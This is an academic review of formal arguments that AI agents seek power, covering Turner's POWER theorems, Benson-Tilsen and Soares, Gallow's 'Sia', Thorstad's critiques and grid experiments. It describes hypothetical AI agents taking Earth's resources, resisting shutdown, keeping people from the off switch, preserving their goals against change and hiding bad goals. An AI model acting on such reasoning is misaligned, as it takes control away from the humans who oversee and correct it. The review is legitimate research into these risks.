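Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens to a forest, and harvesting it is a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares first prove that at least one optimal plan then takes resources from the forest. Other optimal plans may leave the forest alone, because the agent may have no use for the wood. Their second theorem is that every optimal plan takes resources from the forest if the wood would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without the wood.

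Their third theorem covers an agent that values the forest, but by less than it would gain from using the wood. Suppose the agent can make a city worth 10 without the wood and 13 with it, and a felled forest is worth 0 to the agent. If a standing forest is worth 2, the agent will cut it down, because leaving it alone gives a total of only 12. If a standing forest is worth 4, leaving it alone gives 14, so the theorem doesn't apply.

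A universe made of bits illustrates the theorems. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, which represents disorder. The agent can permanently turn a 0 or 1 into X to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit to switch a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others.

If the agent gives one region no weight and the others contain enough 0s, it will turn all the bits in that region, or all but one, into Xs and use the energy to make 1s elsewhere. If it gives the region some weight, it leaves at most one 0 there, since with two 0s it could burn one to turn the other into a 1. In both cases, the agent changes the region a great deal.

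Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI system may take Earth's resources even if it can get more energy from the asteroid belt. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds roughly another 100 million. Anyone who expects the system to leave humans alone because there are plenty of resources elsewhere must show that it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect such a system to trade with humans only while it gains more from trade than it would from force.

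### How much comes from the assumptions

The main step in the proofs is the observation that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so never harm the agent. As in the budget-set argument, an agent with extra resources can leave them unallocated and do whatever it would have done without them.

The model makes this true by design. The agent can store resources without penalty, and its utility depends on the states of regions rather than on what it owns, so owning resources can't in itself lower its utility. The model treats any other agents as part of a region and assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions there. It can't easily represent a rival that responds to the agent's growing stockpile by attacking a different region, because regions affect one another only through the agent's resources.

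The theorems still identify when an optimal agent will take a resource, rather than merely find it useful. But anyone applying them must separately show that a real resource takes few resources to collect and that the agent could do better with it. Money near Alpha Centauri fails the second condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their model simple and acknowledge that it does not cover agents with limited reasoning. They also say that readers who already accept Omohundro's argument will find the theorems trivial.

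Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, thinks Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results are plausible but not very new. An agent that doesn't care about humans will treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without worrying about the beans. He thinks the third theorem raises a more interesting question, because it applies to agents that do care. But transferring resources is often reasonable. To establish a threat to humanity, Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have to show that an agent is likely to find, and judge worthwhile, a transfer large enough to permanently disempower humanity.

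Moral philosophers and decision theorists have long discussed how to avoid such extreme trade-offs, for example by forbidding certain actions or giving priority to the worst off. Thorstad argues that a sophisticated AI system might use similar principles, and that designers could try simple safeguards. They could have the system estimate the probability that humans would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by that probability. They could also give a large weight to the region where humans live, so that the system would rather bring resources into it than take them out.

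A large weight on the human region wouldn't be enough by itself, because the agent also has to value the right things about the region. In the universe of bits, an agent that gives the region a large weight will fill it with 1s, and people who want a pattern of 0s and 1s will lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent is unlikely to value the right things by default, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems don't support this claim. The theorems describe what an agent does with given values, so it takes a separate argument to show what values an AI system will probably have.

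Tarsney objects to the model's detailed assumptions about the environment, such as its separate regions and its rules for producing resources. He thinks results that rely on these assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

Turner had a similar reason for dropping the assumption. He asked what "resources" are and why an AI system's utility function must depend on them. The second question does not quite apply, because in the model utility depends on resources only through what the agent can do with them. The first is harder to answer, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent energy, matter or technology as resources, but their model provides no test for whether something in the world is one.

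Turner's theory needs only states, actions and an unstructured reward function, so it doesn't assume that anything is a resource. But this means it can distinguish money from other things only by the options money provides. In the choice between money and a bow, his theorems depend on money leading to four possible outcomes and the bow to one. If we swapped the labels, the theorems would imply that the bow is better for most goals.

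## Whether the ability to achieve goals is the power people worry about

People who worry about powerful AI mostly fear that it will take control away from humans. Turner and colleagues measure something more general, an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it might have. Several philosophers doubt that anything alarming follows from it.

### Useful by definition

Carlsmith, who argues that AI systems may seek power over humans, writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney). Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks that a claim so easy to establish is uninteresting. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is always worth having, but only because an ability that costs nothing can't leave anyone worse off. The same is true of birthday candles that cost nothing,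 and nobody concludes that a superintelligent machine will probably collect them.

Power in this sense also depends on the agent's goals, because an action that requires one agent to sacrifice something it values may require no sacrifice from another. Gallow points out that if we don't know a machine's goals, we don't know what its power would consist of. We also have no reason to think that humans would lose power whenever the machine gained some.

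This objection applies in part to POWER. By construction, an agent that chooses a position before it learns its goal does best, on average, where POWER is highest. But the claim that most agents that already know their goals will choose the position with more POWER is not true by construction, since it fails in the choice between college and trade school.

Shah and Kosoy had questioned the interpretation of the early result, and Turner conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that the result was "a bit tautological". The later theorems avoid this problem because we can check whether one set of options contains a relabelled copy of another without knowing any agent's goal.

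Tarsney's rankings also compare options without reference to the agent's own goals. He accepts that his simplest theorems are elementary, but replies that we can still use them to work out when an agent may take a risk to gain power, and that they cover familiar cases such as survival and information.

Gallow separately considers definitions of power based on the number of available options, and cites Turner and colleagues as an example. He objects that more power, defined this way, might not be useful. More options take longer to consider, so a sensible person may prefer a short list that somebody else has drawn up. Having far more options than the neighbours may also provoke resentment and competition. Neither problem arises in Turner and colleagues' single-agent model, where deliberation takes no time or effort and nobody resents the agent's advantages unless the modeller writes that into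 the environment. The theorems are still informative, but some of their certainty comes from leaving out problems that real agents face.

The claim that money, computing hardware or command over other people helps achieve many different goals is even further from being true by definition. It can be false, as it is for banknotes near Alpha Centauri, so someone has to examine the circumstances to find out whether it holds.

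### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the point of catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that power may be useful for many goals, but argues that a threat to humanity requires much more than this. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: several things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
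- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

An agent can decline to pursue something that would be useful to it. Thorstad, for example, says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to do what would best serve one of them.

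Gallow makes a similar point with an example that doesn't depend on moral scruples. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. He warns that when people say a machine "will be incentivised" to get something, they may mean only that it would benefit from having it. To predict what the machine will do, we also need to know what it would have to give up to get the thing, how likely it is to succeed, and what else it could do instead.

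Some people have suggested to Gallow that gathering resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the machine's desires. This is convincing when the drawback is harm to other people, which matters only to an agent that cares about them, but less convincing when it is time or a risk of failure. A machine that could almost certainly earn a fortune in an afternoon would give up little by doing so unless its goal was urgent. In another of Gallow's examples the goal is urgent. A machine wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

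Ordinary and catastrophic pursuits of power differ in degree. Most people pursue some money and influence. Far fewer pursue great power in ways that seriously harm others, and hardly anyone tries to control all of humanity. Thorstad thinks this is because most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing, and not only because they expect to fail.

### Power for harmless goals

Thorstad also argues that power in Turner and colleagues' sense may be harmless. More power puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, but the theorems are compatible with goals such as benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. Knowing that an agent seeks power in this sense isn't enough to infer that it will disempower humanity. We also need to know what its goals are and what would satisfy them.

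Carlsmith's argument contains an answer to this. In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith first argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that agents with the right objectives will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong objectives that still look attractive to use. He then argues that some of these misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that their power-seeking will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. His claim about incentives to gain power concerns an agent that already behaves in unintended ways because its objectives are faulty. Tarsney quotes him as saying that such an agent "will generally have incentives, other things equal, to gain and maintain forms of power".

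A machine that uses its power to benefit humanity is not a counterexample to Carlsmith's argument, because the argument is about machines whose goals conflict with ours. The better such a machine is at achieving its goals, the worse the conflict is for us. Tarsney mentions several ways this could end in catastrophe. Humanity might lose its power, and that loss might be terrible in itself. The machine might use its power for a terrible purpose, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might do terrible things to get power, such as killing or enslaving people so that they could never threaten it.

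Tarsney also writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". On this view, Thorstad asks for too much when he wants proof that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue catastrophic power. But Tarsney's 50% is the chance of any tendency to seek power, and the chance of a catastrophe would be lower if many power-seeking agents stopped well short of causing one.

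Thorstad replies to Carlsmith that misalignment also comes in degrees. A machine that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but no one needs to fear it. Carlsmith's argument requires much worse misalignment, and Thorstad describes two possibilities. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent cares far less than it should about some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs human disempowerment. For example, if an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss of 100 and each whale it saves as a gain of 1, it will accept disempowerment to save 101 whales.

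There is some evidence that training can produce the wrong goals. Thorstad describes a program that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts these results but doubts that they carry over to systems with much broader training. He told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model refused, answering that this would cause unnecessary harm.

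That answer is evidence that a language model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do over a long task, with real resources and nobody asking the question. Thorstad acknowledges that an agent with bad goals might have reasons to hide them. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how badly wrong the goals of future systems will be, and a better definition of power would not resolve that.

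### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity

Thorstad takes the theorems of Turner and colleagues to support the claim that an AI system will probably resist being shut down if it is pursuing goals that would disempower humanity. For someone who already expects a system to have such goals, this answers the objection that people could simply switch it off. But it gives no reason to expect such goals. Thorstad therefore argues that Turner and colleagues support the wrong premise, a fault he calls *premise shifting*.

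Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would usually gather resources at the expense of others, which, if true, would help fill this gap. Thorstad considers whether the theorems could support this conjecture. An agent that wants to keep its options open might take as many resources as it can, both to have more options and to stop humans from closing any of them. But Thorstad cites Gallow's reply that disempowering humans may also close options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent could also value having options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

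Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish a drive to disempower humanity. But his version of the shutdown claim is narrower than what Turner and colleagues prove. Their result doesn't assume that the agent's goals are harmful, and it applies to most reshufflings of a reward function, whatever that function rewards. A machine whose only goal was to save whales could therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown, and if people held the switch, it might have a reason to keep them away from it. Those people would then lose some control over the machine, so its ability to achieve its goal would conflict with their power, even though the goal is harmless and the loss may be small. Thorstad agrees that the conflict would become catastrophic if the machine thought it had to disempower humanity completely to avoid shutdown.

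How bad human disempowerment would be depends on what we mean by it. Thorstad reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment, and argues that in many of these senses it could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, people might lose their influence over some major decisions and still live well. Thorstad adds that Turner and colleagues' notion of power corresponds to none of the three. Anyone arguing from POWER to catastrophe therefore has to explain what people would lose and why losing it would be so bad.

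### When one agent's gain is another's loss

In a model with a single agent, other people can appear only as part of the environment. POWER measures how well the agent could do there, but not what happens to anyone else's power. Turner gives an example in which other people's power is unaffected. If an AI system operates in one half of the universe and all the humans are in the other half, the system may have good reasons to gather resources on its own side, but no general reason to seek power over the humans.

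People can even share a space without limiting one another's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested another topping, the rest would defer. Each friend can bring about any outcome with certainty, so in Tarsney's sense each has absolute power. If they wanted different pizzas and refused to give way, one friend could be sure of getting her choice only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly a matter of rivalry in such cases, but he leaves the exact conditions for later work.

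The theory can include power over people by treating it as the ability to produce a particular kind of outcome. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, an essay in political philosophy, defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The outcome may be the shaping of social relations, so a ruler's power over his subjects could include his ability to determine whether they obey. A Markov decision process can represent this if its states record who obeys whom. But POWER averages over goals of every kind, so an agent's ability to command people counts no more than its ability to move objects unless the distribution gives extra weight to goals that involve commanding people.

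### POWER in games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to several agents who affect one another. In its model, each player has several possible goals, called types. Types are drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and then all the players act once, at the same time. A player's strategy specifies what to do for each of its possible types.

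For each of its types, a player could work out the action that would earn it the most if everyone else kept to their strategies. Its POWER is the average of these best results:

POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here σ is the full list of strategies, σ₋ᵢ is the list without player i's, and f is the reward that player i can expect from action a if it has type t. The maximum is over player i's actions and the average over its types. In Stavrianos and Turner's example of a team project, a team member has the most POWER if her colleagues do whatever she wants, and the least if they sabotage her work.

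Their main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. They prove that the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone.

For every type, the best available action yields at least as much reward as what the player actually does, so each player's POWER is at least its expected reward. The expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c. If they add up to exactly c, no player could have done better.

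Suppose Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so c is 1.

| Anna's strategy | Ben's strategy | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Toss the coin | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Toss the coin | Toss the coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

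When both always show heads, Anna wins every time, but Ben could also win every time by switching to tails. Each therefore has the power to win, though they can't both win at once. Stavrianos and Turner make the same point about chess between two beginners, where either player could win easily by playing perfectly. Once nobody is making mistakes that others could exploit, total POWER falls to c. If a change in circumstances then gives one good player more POWER while the total stays the same, the others must have less between them.

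Stavrianos and Turner call this *power-scarcity* and suggest that it matches an earlier intuition that agents don't fight over resources until they are advanced enough. But the players' interests in a constant-sum game are completely opposed by definition. The result describes how power behaves in such a conflict, but doesn't show that humans and AI systems would be in one.

The model also gives a player no way to seek POWER, because a player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula for its POWER. When Anna switches from always showing heads to tossing the coin, her POWER stays at 1 and Ben's falls from 1 to 1/2. The game would need further moves to represent an agent that builds up its position over time. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend their definition to such games.

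At the other extreme, they suspected that if all the players have identical rewards, each will have as much POWER as possible. This needs a further condition, because people with the same goals can still lack power if they fail to coordinate. Suppose two friends each get 1 if they meet at the better of two cafés, 1/2 if they meet at the worse one, and 0 if they miss each other. If each goes to the worse café because the other does, neither can get more than 1/2 by changing only her own plan. Their POWERs then add up to 1, but would add up to 2 if they both went to the better café.

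### Experiments with a human and an AI

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, study a game with many moves in which two simulated agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system, walk around a grid. The human learns first, finding the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policies and let the AI, which has its own reward functions, find the best policy against each frozen policy. They chose this order because they expect a powerful AI system to learn so much faster than people that people would seem not to learn at all.

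The AI's POWER in a given arrangement of the two agents is the average value of its best policies, rescaled as in the single-agent formula. The human's POWER is the average value of the policies it had before the AI adapted to them, which may no longer be its best. It therefore measures how well those old policies work in a world that the AI dominates, and a human who could also adapt might do better.

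Harris and Suo use the correlation between the two agents' rewards, β, to measure how far their goals agree. They use the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all the arrangements, α, to measure how far their instrumental values agree. Both run from −1 to 1. If α is negative, arrangements that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less. They acknowledge that β would be a poor measure of agreement in real applications, because even when β is high, the few states the AI likes best could be the ones the human likes least, and the AI would head for those.

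Harris and Suo began with a three-by-three grid. When the agents had identical rewards, their POWERs were identical too, so α was 1. When the rewards were independent, α was about −0.5. Harris and Suo then mixed the two cases in varying proportions and found that β had to reach about 0.2 before α rose to zero. They call the pattern *instrumental misalignment-by-default*, because the agents' interests conflict unless somebody works to align their goals.

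They next tried a maze with 31 open squares and independent rewards. In one version, the agents could pass through each other and share a square, which allowed 961 arrangements. In the other, they could not share a square, which left 930. The table gives α for each version.

| Discount rate γ | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

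Banning the agents from sharing a square reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. At a γ of 0.1, an agent gives most weight to its next few moves, and it loses some of these when the other agent is beside it. One comparison keeps the human in the same place and puts the AI either next to it in a corridor or further away at a junction. When they could share a square, the human had more POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.680) than at the junction (0.653), because the AI had fewer moves available in the corridor. When they couldn't, the human had slightly less POWER with the AI in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because the AI blocked its way. The AI also had less POWER when the human was next to it, so both benefited from keeping apart.

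At a γ of 0.99, the AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to shut it in. The human's POWER was much lower in those arrangements. This effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

The corridor is the clearest example in this work of how one agent's general ability to achieve goals can include power over another. The AI has no particular wish to imprison the human, but being able to do so is valuable to it on average. But the figures measure POWER, not how often the AI actually shuts the human in, which need not increase with POWER.

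The agents can pass through each other, but they still conflict because each reward belongs to a pair of positions, one for each agent. Harris and Suo explain in a note that when one agent moves, the other therefore faces a new set of rewards. In effect, they have given each agent goals about where the other one is. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position, its POWER would too, and the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all 961 arrangements would be exactly zero.

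The values of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore depend on the assumption that each agent cares about the other's position. This assumption isn't unreasonable, since people often care about what others are doing, but the results don't show that agents will compete merely because their goals are unrelated.

Harris and Suo say their work falls far short of a comprehensive study and that they base their conclusions on anecdotal examples. They always drew rewards uniformly and independently, but they expect real rewards to be sparser and often to include a few very large ones. The ban on sharing a square was the simplest physical interaction they could think of. In early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning. They believe misalignment by default is a robust effect but accept that they could be wrong. They are most interested in finding settings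 where it doesn't occur.

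## Whether counting reward functions predicts behaviour

Turner and colleagues count reward functions when they prove that an action is optimal for most of them. Anyone who concludes from this that real agents will probably take that action is treating the count as a probability. This is reasonable only if the model's states distinguish outcomes that agents care about separately, and if agents are about equally likely to have any of the counted reward functions.

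### Ten wrappers

In the candy environment, a very patient agent takes the candy for one third of reward functions, because candy is one of three final states. Suppose we describe the candy in more detail, so that an agent that takes it must also make a permanent choice among ten wrappers. The table gives the results for γ near 1.

| How we describe the candy | POWER after taking the candy | Share of reward functions for which taking it is optimal |
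|---|---|---|
| One state | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Ten wrappers with independent uniform rewards | 10/11 | 5/6 |
| Ten wrappers with mostly shared rewards | about 0.54 | about 0.36 |
| Ten wrappers that must all have the same reward | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With independent rewards, POWER after taking the candy is the average of the highest of ten random numbers, and ten of the twelve final states now lie beyond the candy. Waiting still leads to a POWER of 2/3, so taking the candy is now better on both measures. If all the wrappers must have the same reward, being able to choose between them adds no value, and the values are the same as before. In the third row, nine tenths of each wrapper's reward comes from a random number that all ten share, and one tenth comes from its own random number.

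A collector of wrappers has more options in the detailed version, but the extra options benefit hardly anyone else. The theory doesn't determine which version to use, because a Markov decision process takes its list of states as given.

Comparing reshuffled rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent wants only a hug, so that hug has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0. If we move the 1 to each of the twelve final states in turn, ten of the twelve resulting agents want only one particular wrapper. We could rule these agents out by requiring all wrappers to have the same reward, but that in effect takes us back to a single candy state.

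### Dreamland

Thorstad applies a similar idea to shutdown. He starts with an environment from Turner and colleagues in which an agent can shut down at once, enter the left room or enter the right room. In the right room, it can stay in either of two places. In the left room, it can stay in one place or keep moving between that place and another.

Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, and the agent can also stay where it is, then Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of every route through either room. The theorem about relabelled copies then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal over entering either room, whatever the discount rate. Thorstad suggests filling Dreamland with harmless internal processes such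 as counting sheep. The reasoning that led Turner and colleagues to expect agents to avoid shutdown would then lead us to expect most agents to enter Dreamland and count sheep.

Thorstad offers Turner and colleagues two replies and argues that both create problems for them. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then designers could remove the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland, and he thinks a threat so easily removed isn't a serious existential risk.

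Alternatively, they could reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are similar and value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply. But if it is right, replacing one shutdown state with a thousand would hardly change the agent's behaviour, so the fact that shutdown is only one state among many was never a good reason to expect agents to avoid it.

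A defender of the theorems might answer that few goals depend on the number of sheep, while many depend on the state of the outside world. It would then make sense to count shutdown as one outcome and the states of the outside world as many. This is plausible, but it relies on a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and the theorems were supposed to work without such a claim.

### Helping or robbing a pedestrian

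Even if everyone agrees on the list of states, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by reshuffling its rewards. Suppose an agent in the original environment values shutdown at 3, the two places in the left-hand room at 2 each, the two in the right-hand room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. If we assign the same eight numbers to the states in every possible way, shutdown is the single best outcome for an agent that maximises average reward in only about 19% of cases. But the agent acts on the values it actually has, and Thorstad calls the reshuffled versions "motivationally inert".

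He thinks the most natural defence of the count is that the agent got its values by luck. Slightly different design or training might easily have given it one of the reshuffled versions of those values, most of which favour avoiding shutdown. People who train many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown. But Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't show how easily an agent could have ended up with other values.

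Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Suppose he can either help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. He accepts that some people may have had such values, but he finds it implausible that he could easily have been one of them, even with different parents and a different upbringing.

Adding more possible crimes raises the share of reshuffled values that favour a crime, but it makes Thorstad no more likely to commit one. If he also values blackmailing the old lady at −150 and murdering her at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four options, and 18 of them favour a crime. With 99 possible crimes, 99% of the assignments would favour one.

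The example is persuasive partly because most people's upbringing gives them strong and repeated reasons not to rob anyone. An AI system's training may provide much less guidance on whether to let people switch it off in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is a prediction about how training works, so counting reward functions can't support or refute it.

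### What Turner and colleagues concede

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote among the members of an orbit, but acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. They argue that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power in environments where their theorems apply. But they accept that designers' efforts to choose good reward functions provide such information, even if safe ones are hard to specify.

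This concession can change the numbers substantially. Suppose designers succeed in giving an agent Thorstad's shutdown-favouring values nine times out of ten, and otherwise give it one of the reshuffled versions at random. Shutdown then fails to be the single best outcome in about 8% of cases, instead of 81%. The 8% depends on how often the designers fail and in what ways, and the theorems cover neither. Real mistakes are also unlikely to resemble random reshuffling, because a designer is probably more likely to misjudge the value of a hug slightly than to give it the value intended for a wrapper.

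In his 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues need to argue, rather than assume, that choosing a good reward function is hard. He thinks that even if reshuffling the rewards of any good reward function produces many bad ones, this shows at most that designers should exercise some judgement. He also questions whether a result about rewards attached directly to states applies to an agent that can weigh reasons for and against shutting down.

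Turner and colleagues may still be right that safe reward functions are hard to specify, but their theorems don't measure that difficulty. So the evidence would have to come from cases such as the program that put a bucket over its head.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow makes the probabilities explicit in *Instrumental Divergence*. He asks what a hypothetical superintelligent agent, Sia, would be likely to do if her desires were completely random. He doubts they would be random, since training Sia for a task might well make her want to do it, but he grants the assumption for the sake of argument.

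Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function that gives a number to each possible world, meaning each way things might turn out. Higher numbers mean that a world satisfies her desires better. He considers the desires random if our uncertainty about them meets three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy her to the same degree, μ.
- Each world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
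- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

He doesn't put probabilities on the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Some of his results hold for every decision of a certain type, while others depend on the particular decision.

He also assumes that each world includes a record of what Sia chose, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Decision theorists call this a grand-world decision. Gallow assumes this because Sia might care about the act itself. If she most wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, she might not want to take a break to turn people into computing hardware, and a model of her choice shouldn't rule that preference out. He contrasts this with earlier formal work, including work by Turner and colleagues, which he says usually allows different acts to have the same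 outcome.

### How strong the biases are

Gallow proves that, in a single decision that leads to no later ones, Sia is as likely to prefer any act A to another act B as to prefer B to A. This holds even if A is watering a plant and B is seizing a power station. Sia must prefer an act to every alternative for it to be the best, so no act has more than a one-in-two chance of being the best.

Gallow also proves that with n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one Sia chooses. That minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. He is willing to call an act convergent in a minimal sense if its chance is above 1/n. So an act can be convergent in this sense even when Sia will probably do something else.

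The first bias he finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. To prove it, he assumes Sia's desires follow a normal distribution with the same mean, μ, and the same spread for every world. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of her desires for the worlds it might lead to. Averaging over many worlds tends to cancel out extremes, so an uncertain act usually has an expected utility close to μ. The expected utility of a more certain act varies more widely, so it is more likely to be the highest or the lowest. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to world W, the spread of its expected utility is proportional to √ΣP(W)².

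Suppose Sia can choose among three acts. The first leads to one world for certain, the second to either of two equally likely worlds, and the third to any of four.

| Number of equally likely worlds | Relative spread of expected utility | Chance that Sia chooses the act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 38% |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 33% |
| 4 | 0.5 | about 29% |

These percentages match those in Gallow's illustration. The bias is modest, since an act that leads to four possible worlds is still chosen more than a quarter of the time.

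When Sia faces a series of decisions, she is also biased towards options that leave her more choices later. In Gallow's example, she sees one prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, each equally likely to be her favourite, and she has to take the last one if she reaches it. She will then wait on the first day with probability 9/10.

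This is true under two theories of how rational agents plan. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it would choose on later days, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The bias can therefore be much stronger here than in a single decision.

The last bias is towards preserving one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. She can reach three worlds, one in which she changes her desires and gets a, and two in which she keeps them and gets a or b. If each world is equally likely to be the best by her present desires, the chance that she keeps them is two thirds. Gallow claims only that the chance is above one half. He expects the same bias in many other decisions,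 but not in all.

Gallow's calculation assumes that Sia judges the future by her present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, even goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's model supports most, doesn't follow from instrumental rationality alone.

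### Why Gallow does not call this power-seeking

A preference for leaving less to chance may discourage some of the behaviour on Bostrom's list. Sia may not know what choices she would make after improving her intelligence, so improving it could leave more to chance than staying as she is. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which could be very hard to predict.

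Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either. Similarly, Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

The bias towards having more choices doesn't necessarily favour survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she can fire at most nine shots, she has ten plans, since she can stop before any of the nine or fire them all. Nine of these plans begin with a shot, so if Sia is resolute and equally likely to adopt any plan, she will fire at least once with probability 9/10.

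This result depends on treating worlds as different when she fires a different number of shots. If Sia cared only about whether she was alive at the end, and was equally likely to prefer being alive or dead, she would play only half the time. The nine plans that begin with a shot affect the count in much the same way as the ten wrappers. So the example shows that a bias towards more choices can differ from a bias towards survival, but it doesn't show that real agents would be drawn to Russian roulette.

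Gallow takes the bias towards preserving desires more seriously. If Sia wants to keep her present desires, she might not let people shut her down to change them. But people could also help her satisfy those desires, and this bias might not outweigh the others in a complicated decision. He concludes that the three biases may give some reason for concern but don't, on their own, make existential catastrophe the default outcome.

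Gallow's random desires are also unlike any that we would expect from training. He draws the value of each world independently, so on average his hypothetical agent, Sia, cares no more about the difference between a world at peace and a world at war than about the difference between two worlds identical except for one grain of sand. His results describe what we could predict if we knew almost nothing about an agent's desires. He calls for more empirical work on what AI systems will want, if they will want anything. Thorstad similarly concludes that arguments for dangerous power-seeking need substantial assumptions about how agents learn and what they are like.

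### Small changes or better technology

A critic challenged Gallow online with a choice between two plans. One makes a million small changes to the world. The other first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Gallow's theorem implies that random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. The critic accepted this, but argued that most agents would still improve their technology first because it would give them more control later.

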